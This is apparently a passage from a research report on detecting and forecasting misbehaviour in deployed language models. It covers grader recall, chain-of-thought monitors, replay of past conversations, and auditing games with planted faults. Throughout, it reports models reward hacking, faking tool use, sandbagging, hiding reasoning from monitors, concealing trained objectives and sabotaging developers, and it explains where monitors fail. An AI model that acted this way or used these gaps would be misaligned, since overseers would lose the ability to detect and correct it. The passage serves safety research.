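One way to raise precision is to have a second grader check the flagged answers. In the example with 131 flags, the second grader might keep 90% of the 31.5 correct flags and 10% of the 100 false ones, leaving about 28 correct and ten false. Precision would rise from 24% to 74%, while overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Reading 131 answers takes little work compared with reading 100,000. The gain depends on the second grader making different mistakes from the first, because two graders with the same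 misunderstanding of translation would keep the same false flags.

### Graders that rely on the chain of thought

Some definitions of faults require access to the model's reasoning. For example, an invented reference looks like an honest mistake unless the chain of thought shows that the model didn't believe it. Sheahan and Carroll tested the effect of losing that access by grading new answers to public conversations and comparing the estimated rates with those in real ChatGPT use. Hiding the chain of thought made the error in the estimate about three times as large for concealed uncertainty. Across all their misalignment categories, the average error grew only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

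A measured rate can therefore change because a model writes its reasoning differently. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought was much better at identifying destructive changes to a user's files by GPT-5.6 Sol than by GPT-5.5. Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI points out that the deletions were easier to detect, not necessarily more common.

When tools failed, the effect was reversed. In its reasoning, Sol often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it, and only the final answer presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that couldn't read the answer missed these cases. A grader that reads both the reasoning and the answer is more likely to catch them, but it still depends on the reasoning to identify faults defined by what the model believed.

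The problem may be growing, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When told to avoid detection in tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors. These tests don't show that it does so in ordinary use, and OpenAI's other evaluations found it better behaved than Sol. But if Astra's measured rate of fabricated facts were lower than Sol's, OpenAI would have to check whether the model was fabricating less or the grader was missing more.

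### Telling a change from ordinary variation

If the published rates come from samples of about 200,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, luck in sampling is a very poor explanation for the rise in emotional reliance. The typical random error in a count is about its square root. GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6 per 100,000 corresponds to about 25 cases, with an error of about five, or 2.5 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate of 32.1 corresponds to about 225 cases, with an error of about 15, or 2.1 per 100,000. The gap of 19.5 is about six times the combined error. The smaller 20% rise in fabricated facts is still about four times its combined error.

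Real variation is harder to deal with, because changes in users or system prompts can change a rate while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the median category varied more within one release than between adjacent releases, and that the opposite was true only for the largest changes, above the 75th percentile.

Suppose a fault's weekly rate ranges from 200 to 300 per 100,000 answers under one model, and the next model raises it by 20% in every week. The new range is 240 to 360, so a rate of 260 would be normal under either model. If the developer investigates only when the rate passes 300, it may not notice the increase for weeks. If it investigates at 250, it will probably have many false alarms. Reading ten times as many answers would give a more precise rate for each week, but the ranges would still overlap.

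The most direct solution is to give both models the same traffic. In an A/B test, the two groups use ChatGPT during the same week, so a school holiday affects both. OpenAI measured GPT-5's lower rate of sycophancy this way. An A/B test works only while some users still have the old model. A developer can also give both models the same past conversations, which also lets it forecast rates before release.

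Tracking many categories creates another source of false alarms. To compare simulated rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if the two true rates were equal. It treated a probability below 10% as a sign of real change and made no correction for the number of categories. With 20 independent categories and no real changes, such a test could produce about two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one could be as high as:

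1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Dividing the cutoff by 20, to 0.5%, would reduce that chance to about 10%, but smaller real changes would more often go unnoticed or take longer to confirm.

### How the sampling rate becomes a delay

A small sample can detect a rare fault if the developer waits long enough. The expected wait is:

days = cases needed ÷ (answers graded per day × rate × recall)

Williams and colleagues collected about 700,000 conversations over two weeks, or 50,000 a day. With perfect recall and a goal of 20 cases, that pace gives these waits:

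| Fault rate per 100,000 | Expected cases per day | Time to 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 322 (fabricated facts) | 161 | 3 hours |
| 32 (emotional reliance) | 16 | 30 hours |
| 2.9 (the detectable threshold) | 1.4 | 14 days |
| 0.1 (one answer in a million) | 0.05 | 400 days |

Grading 5,000 answers a day would make the waits ten times as long, and a recall of 50% would double them. These waits apply to a fault that was absent before. A rise in an existing fault takes longer to confirm, because the developer has to distinguish it from the usual variation.

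The June 2026 paper followed a much slower schedule. Its measurement window opened a week after release, so a fault that lasted only five days, like the flattery in the GPT-4o update, would have ended before counting began. The researchers waited until April 21, almost four weeks after the window closed, to look at the GPT-5.4 results, so that the results wouldn't influence their forecasts. The schedule therefore doesn't show how quickly OpenAI's routine monitoring works. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it keeps monitoring categories of disallowed content after launch, but it gives no sampling rate or timetable.

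OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, which removes the wait for a sample, but someone still has to review the flags. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day that involve tools, and the monitor wrongly flags one sound answer in 10,000. That would produce about 1,000 false flags a day. If ten reviewers could each check 50 flags a day, the backlog would grow by at least 500 a day, and a faulty answer could wait weeks for review.

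## Replaying past conversations to find new faults

When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, its reasoning version sometimes used ChatGPT's web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Someone who asked what their rent would be after a 7% increase might see signs of a search and trust the answer more, although the model had consulted no source.

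OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the habit as a form of reward hacking. In a December 2025 post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, OpenAI researchers attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI's 2026 publications on the habit don't include any of the three findings needed to establish its cause, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account.

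Calculator hacking continued after OpenAI described it publicly, which it did within seven weeks of GPT-5.1's release. It appeared in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 answers and 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. GPT-5.1 almost certainly had a higher rate. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of deceptive answers in live traffic falls from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, but the company doesn't say how much of that fall came from a reduction in calculator hacking.

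OpenAI was watching for calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations." The company had tested the model on past conversations and judged that very significant increases in misbehavior were unlikely. Calculator hacking then tripled, though it still affected only about one answer in 2,800. OpenAI hasn't explained the increase. Heavier tool use could be the cause, as it could be for the rise in lies about tools.

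### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's test on past conversations is called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
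4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each one, and count. The share of faulty answers is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The prompts are ordinary requests, so nobody has to guess what might provoke a fault. If the audit finds one, the developer can fix it before any user sees it.

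Replay could also help trace a fault to the reward that caused it. A developer could train a second version of the new model without the suspected reward, then replay the same conversations through both versions without exposing users to either. OpenAI doesn't report having tried this.

In each replayed conversation, the new model writes only one answer, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Replaying would therefore partly hide, for example, a fault that builds up as a model responds to its own flattery. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

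### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the same 20 categories of misbehavior as in their counts of live traffic. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast that rates would stay the same should correlate well with the outcome, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model.

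It is harder to predict whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's main comparison covers nine categories of forbidden content over three launches, or 27 changes in rate. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction for 12 of these. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose by two-thirds instead of the predicted fall.

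OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted seven of the 13 correctly. In three of the five cases where only replay was right, the difficult prompts produced no extremist content from either model, so they gave no prediction. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so it needs to know how far to trust replay's predictions of large changes. Judging by the paper's rounded rates, replay predicted a large change 12 times in these categories. Ten of the changes went in the predicted direction, and seven were by a factor of at least 1.5. A predicted increase is therefore worth investigating, but it may not happen.

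#### The comparison with unchanged rates

The simplest possible forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had registered the prediction that replay would do better than this. They scored each forecast with a standard measure:

score = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the real one. Lower scores are better. The best possible forecast is p = r, and a forecast far below the real rate gets a heavy penalty.

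Replay's forecast scored better than a forecast of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers recalculated the average for every way of swapping the two forecasts' scores within categories, about a million combinations. In 66% of them, replay did at least as well as it actually had (p = 0.66). The study found no evidence that replay was more accurate overall than assuming no change.

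Three faults largely determined the result. For lies about tools, replay forecast a rate of 198.2 per 100,000, close to the real rate of 206.8, while GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65.0. For fabricated facts, replay forecast 127.2, but the real rate was 322.3, and GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 was much closer. Replay's other large failure was on calculator hacking. Differences across the remaining 17 categories nearly canceled out.

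In eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the new rate more accurately than assuming no change did. It did so in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed less. Assuming no change is hard to improve on when the rate changes little, and GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories.

#### Corrections after the results

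The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, the miscopied rate for fabricated facts and an error in how they had turned the difficult-prompt results into forecasts.

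| Forecasts | Better than unchanged rates | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made replay look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the team of adjusting the analysis in its own favor. But the corrections were small, and they reduced replay's advantage over difficult prompts from strong to marginal. Williams and colleagues caution that the corrected result doesn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

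### Why replay missed most of the calculator hacking

Replay forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. The real rate was about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release, which let them split the error into two factors:

forecast ÷ real rate = (GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ GPT-5.4 replayed on its own) × (GPT-5.4 replayed on its own ÷ real rate)

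The first factor is the use of older conversations. The second is the replay environment, because the model and conversations are the same and only the surrounding software and tools differ.

Without the environment's effect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have reduced the measured rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they didn't use the same software that generates answers for users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They don't identify which difference in the software suppressed this fault. Such differences could easily hide a browsing fault, since a model can't misuse a browser that is missing or broken.

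The two factors can also pull in opposite directions and partly cancel out. An accurate forecast is therefore not proof of an accurate simulation.

Replaying past conversations failed to predict the rise in emotional reliance, the tracked fault closest to sycophancy. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was 32.1. The age of the replayed conversations can't fully explain an error that large.

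By July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation substantially. In a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for faults such as deception. Some errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI also began comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, instead of with the old model's real traffic. If the environment hides seven-eighths of the cases in both replays, the ratio between the two models' rates is still correct. This works only if enough cases remain. At the forecast rate for GPT-5.4, a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about two cases of calculator hacking.

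The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. That is encouraging, but the earlier failure involved this same fault, and a low median error doesn't rule out a large error in one category. A count of calculator hacking in Sol's real traffic would be much better evidence.

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July improvements to the simulation had changed its methods so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the model's real rates. It promises to make such comparisons a priority. Running the old version of the simulation alongside the new one for a single release would have avoided the problem.

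### Searching for faults that nobody has listed

Forecasts cover only listed faults, so finding new ones depends on the audit in the third step. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new fault they know of in ChatGPT traffic from the four models.

This is a single retrospective success, since the researchers already knew about the fault. OpenAI also says that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. A rarer or subtler behavior would be harder to spot. Audits of real GPT-5.4 conversations and simulated GPT-5.6 Sol answers found no new misbehavior, but the audits could have missed some.

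OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test of sensitivity to new faults. The test used a related monitor that reads the work of coding agents inside the company and rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers serious acts that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI took real cases that people had already labeled, removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, and reran the monitor.

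The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4. The monitor would therefore usually flag a serious new kind of fault, but more often than not at too low a level for a person to see it. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pass unusual lower-level cases to reviewers.

The audit also covered only misaligned behavior, which might not have included frequent mentions of goblins. Replay could still have helped reveal that habit if developers had counted every word in the old and new models' answers to the same messages. A word that had become nearly three times as common would have stood out even if no one had suspected it. OpenAI notes that deployment simulation can measure any property of a model's answers, but it doesn't mention this kind of word count in its publications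 on the method.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read and change files, run programs or contact other services. By the time a developer replays the task, those files and services will have changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems is also dangerous, because the model could delete data or leak secrets.

OpenAI instead has another model play the part of the tools. It reads each command and writes the response that the real tool might have returned. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four kinds of help:

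- the record of the original task, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

Researchers tested the method on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the real ending of a task and a simulated one and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special help, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help. A judge guessing at random would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time.

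The result depends on how good the judge is. The judge and simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and agents improved the instructions for each over eight rounds. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge a simulation of Sol, the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The judge may have become better at spotting simulations, or the simulations may have become less realistic.

A simulated tool's response can be convincing and still be wrong. The original record helps most when the new model repeats the old model's commands and least when it does something different, which may well be how a new fault begins. Comparing simulated and real misbehavior rates is a better check on the simulator. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with simulated tools and got rates just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

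These simulations have since predicted an increase in misbehavior that also appeared in real use. GPT-5.5 had looked slightly worse than GPT-5.4, but nearly all the difference was in minor faults, and both models had a level 3 rate of 0.01%. GPT-5.6 Sol committed level 3 acts more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of Sol. The company warns that its employees' work differs from that of customers, so the rates don't apply directly to the public.

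### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders cannot access private ChatGPT conversations, but they can replay those in the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

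Sheahan and Carroll used five models to look more closely at where these forecasts fail. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six faults tied to tool use or long tasks as for the other categories. The six are misrepresented work, false promises of background work, fabricated facts, lies about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. Several of these are among the faults that a faulty reward could most plausibly teach, so public data is weakest for some of the faults that most need an outside check.

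This is partly because WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly simple. About two-thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Even so, replaying them with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, which shows that simple conversations can reveal a fault that emerged years later.

These results may be better than an outsider could achieve. Sheahan and Carroll generated the answers with the same safety systems as OpenAI's deployed models, and they could check their results against OpenAI's private rates. A researcher who uses a model through the API might not get the tools and instructions that ChatGPT supplies, and calculator hacking can't occur without a browser.

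Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned answers. Their ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for audits on invented scenarios, for the 11 models that both covered. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

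### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users and so hide the fault the test is meant to reveal. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions.

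In replays, GPT-5.2 was also slightly less likely to mention being tested than in real use. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models treat failing tools as a sign of a test, and that this happens less in replays without simulated tools. A new model might find more signs of a test in answers that an older model wrote, but the comparison didn't test this because it only replayed GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations.

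## Testing auditors on models with planted faults

An audit that finds no new faults, such as OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, may have missed some, and auditors can't tell from live traffic whether it did. Measuring an audit's recall, the share of existing faults that it finds, requires a complete list of faults, which nobody has for a deployed model.

A second audit helps only a little in estimating how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one audit finds eight faults, another finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second audit found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the model has 12, and two remain undiscovered. But this estimate assumes that the audits don't tend to miss the same faults, and it leaves out any fault that neither method can detect.

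Researchers can plant faults in a model so that they have a list to check auditors' findings against. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to misbehave in a known way, and auditors investigate the model without being told what the fault is. The share of planted faults that the auditors find is their recall for the kinds of faults that researchers know how to plant.

### A model trained to please reward models

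Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The planted fault was an objective to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that they rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Another was that they penalize nullable types, a feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

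Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, describe an open copy of the model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3, that combined three kinds of training:

1. invented documents about the reward-model biases
2. example conversations in which an assistant exploits them
3. comparisons that favor answers keeping the objective secret

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the stories such documents tell. Oxford researchers examine more than 500 reward models and find that they favor things users dislike, such as inappropriate chocolate. In the story, reward models also give very low scores to answers that admit a flaw in training. A model trained to believe this and to seek high scores would therefore avoid mentioning such a flaw.

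The example conversations left out some of the biases as a test. The copy exploited at least one of these anyway, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency, not only separate habits. If a real model had such a tendency, correcting each known bad behavior would not remove the tendency that produces new ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer.

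Auditors in the game had to find the cause of the model's behavior, which is harder than noticing odd recipes. But no actual reward model had favored chocolate in recipes. The researchers taught the model its beliefs about reward models directly, through training documents that someone could later search. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, flattery could increase without any training document describing the reward behind it.

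### Auditing agents

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Anthropic replaced the human teams with agents, which are language models that plan an investigation and use tools to carry it out. An agent starts each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat the game many times and measure how much a particular tool helps.

The investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success depended heavily on searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which analyze the model's internal activity. Outsiders usually can't use either on a commercial model. These rates may also be too high, because Anthropic had used this auditing game to develop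 the agent.

A second agent writes tests for a fault that researchers describe to it. Its test distinguished models with the fault from models without it in 88% of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behavior. It found seven of ten planted faults, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. It also found behaviors in Claude Opus 4 that had not been planted, including one that Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

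Measuring an audit's false alarms requires models without the fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models in a test of Anthropic's release audit. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three models in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

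### Finding the habits without the objective

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models report their own faults. They trained hundreds of models to have known habits, then trained one small add-on, an introspection adapter, that makes such a model describe its habit when asked. The adapter also works on related models that were not used to train it.

On the open copy of the reward-pleasing model, 100 general questions brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter. But the model never stated that it was pursuing reward scores, so an auditor would still have needed to work out what connected the 16 biases.

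The adapter also produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of answers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance. Other misaligned models without that training made the same claim in 15.8% of answers, and a developer would need this baseline to interpret the 33.0%.

*Diff Mining* compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words before and after training. The words that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which pointed to two of the biases. "AI" also ranked near the top, a clue to what the biases had in common. The method needs the earlier version of the model, which a developer would have but a customer wouldn't.

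### Success rates on 56 models

A single game can't show which kinds of faults an auditor misses. AuditBench therefore covers 14 faults, each of which Sheshadri and colleagues planted in Llama 3.3 in four ways. They taught the model the fault through either example conversations or invented documents, then trained it not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalizes confessions. In the benchmark's first version, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained not to, and on about 2% after the stronger method, according to the team's March 2026 summary.

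The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After investigating, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a grader judges any of them correct. Each rate below comes from 16 attempts on each of the 56 models.

| Help in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
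| Batches of answers whose opening words another model supplies | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text that the model continues | 58.0% |

The 35.5% rate is the most relevant to outsiders, since most developers' APIs offer something close to ordinary chat. The scoring is lenient in that an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

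The last three methods take the model out of its usual assistant role, using many varied prompts generated by another model. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it succeeded only 34.5–35.0% of the time. It often ignored the tools, and it never asked for raw text in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have.

The way the researchers planted a fault mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the fault from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. Continuing raw text worked on 86.6% of attempts in the first group, probably because those models had learned the fault from the same kind of text. In the second group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that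 of ordinary chat, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

A model that acquires a habit from a reward hasn't normally read thousands of documents describing that habit, so the high rates for document-trained models are poor evidence about reward-induced faults. The lower rates may be better evidence, though Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future models.

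### Which faults the agent missed

Two of the 14 faults are forms of sycophancy, and a single recall figure for both would hide how differently the agent did on them. It reliably found constant flattery through ordinary chat, because nearly every answer contained some. It identified the other fault, a tendency to agree with users who were wrong, in only 17 of 64 attempts (27%). With Petri's summaries, which cover longer conversations, that rose to 41 of 64.

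Petri's summaries also distracted the agents from other faults. With chat alone, agents detected that a model was withholding information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but with the summaries they detected it in 37. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these agents asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

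Faults with narrow triggers were the hardest to find through chat. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and the agent rarely thought to claim to be one. When the model wrote messages as if it were the user, some of its invented users worked at Anthropic. This clue let the agent find the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

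In other cases, the agent had the evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries directly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents called this sycophancy. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, a typical form of reward hacking. An interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming contests, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

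### A fault that nobody planted

AuditBench also produced an accidental fault. In a later quality check, Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for behavior other than the planted faults. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the audited model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. All but five of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confession.

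The researchers traced the behavior to that training. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer, and these messages were labeled as good answers, so training reinforced writing the user's part. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of test answers to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

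This is close to a reward-induced fault, since the model learned the behavior from a mistaken mark of approval. The evidence for the cause is also stronger than in either of OpenAI's best-documented cases, because the researchers repeated the training without the error. But the fault was very common and easy to recognize once someone looked. The scan found no other unplanned fault that the researchers could reproduce reliably, and its recall for subtler ones is unknown.

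### How Petri generates an audit

Petri tests finished models in invented conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the process:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. It might ask whether a model knowingly endorses a bad idea when the user claims to be an expert.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation. It plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can go back and try another approach.
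3. A judge model quotes the important moments, writes a summary and scores the conversation. The default list has 36 scores, including deception of the user and general misbehavior.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting conversations and improves the seeds.

The first release compared 14 models on 111 seeds. To reduce favoritism, five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Some judges still seemed slightly biased toward models from their own developer.

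The scores depend on how many seeds invite a behavior, so they don't measure its prevalence. If a model flattered the user in every conversation that invited flattery and in no others, its average score would be 9% if 10 of the 111 seeds invited flattery and 45% if 50 did. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing scores between models and not interpreting a score by itself.

Petri can find behavior that the seeds don't target, because the judge also notes anything else that deserves attention. Its coverage still depends mainly on what researchers think to test, since Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing scenarios from scratch. Most of the original seeds involved dramatic situations such as opportunities for sabotage, so an everyday conversation about cleaning an oven would be an unlikely seed.

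Models also sometimes recognize Petri's scenarios as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, revised the old ones and introduced a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, the revisions and the filter led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Several models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the more realistic conversations hid the opportunities for misbehavior among ordinary details, so some models missed them. A lower score after such a change doesn't mean a model has become safer.

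Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs developed a current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. It includes more than 170 seeds.

### Why Petri agrees with ordinary conversations

The 11 models covered by both Petri, which uses invented crises, and Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat ranking, which uses ordinary chat, came out in nearly the same order, so developers have little need to choose between the two rankings. The Spearman correlation was 0.973, where 1 means the same order, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both.

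One possible explanation is that both methods measure a general tendency to behave safely. A model that is honest about small things may also avoid sabotaging its developer. If so, easy-to-run tests on old conversations would provide some evidence about rare and serious misbehavior.

The other, less encouraging explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failings, such as inventing facts, following instructions badly or refusing the wrong requests. The agreement would then show that both methods measure ordinary quality, but provide little evidence about high-stakes behavior. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Ranking the models separately on Petri's rarest and most serious behaviors would help settle this, if those behaviors occurred often enough to compare.

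Much of the agreement could also arise because newer models tended to do better on both measures. Even two tests of different qualities could therefore rank 11 models from several generations in a similar order. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

On any of these explanations, an overall ranking is a poor way to detect a new reward-induced fault. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, for example, rose by about two answers in every 10,000, and this comparison used 10,000 prompts. Such a small change would barely affect a model's overall rate, let alone its rank. Anthropic also cautioned in August 2026 that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

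### How closely planted faults resemble accidental ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find, mainly because researchers usually teach them in a short, narrow course of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets, and found that comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training can reveal what it was taught, even when the model is reading unrelated text. A commercial model learns from many tasks and rewards at once, so the effects of one bad reward may be much less distinct.

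Success on planted faults doesn't guarantee that a tool will help auditors with real ones. In one set of AuditBench models, a tool that describes internal activity in words helped an auditing agent find a planted bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 through chat alone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviors that nobody had planted. They changed parts of the prompts and asked agents to predict how the model's behavior would change. Agents with tools for reading internal activity did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from identifying a fault.

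Planted faults also usually appear much more often within their own subject than accidental faults do in ordinary use. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, an agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen answers would have only a 30% chance of seeing even one case.

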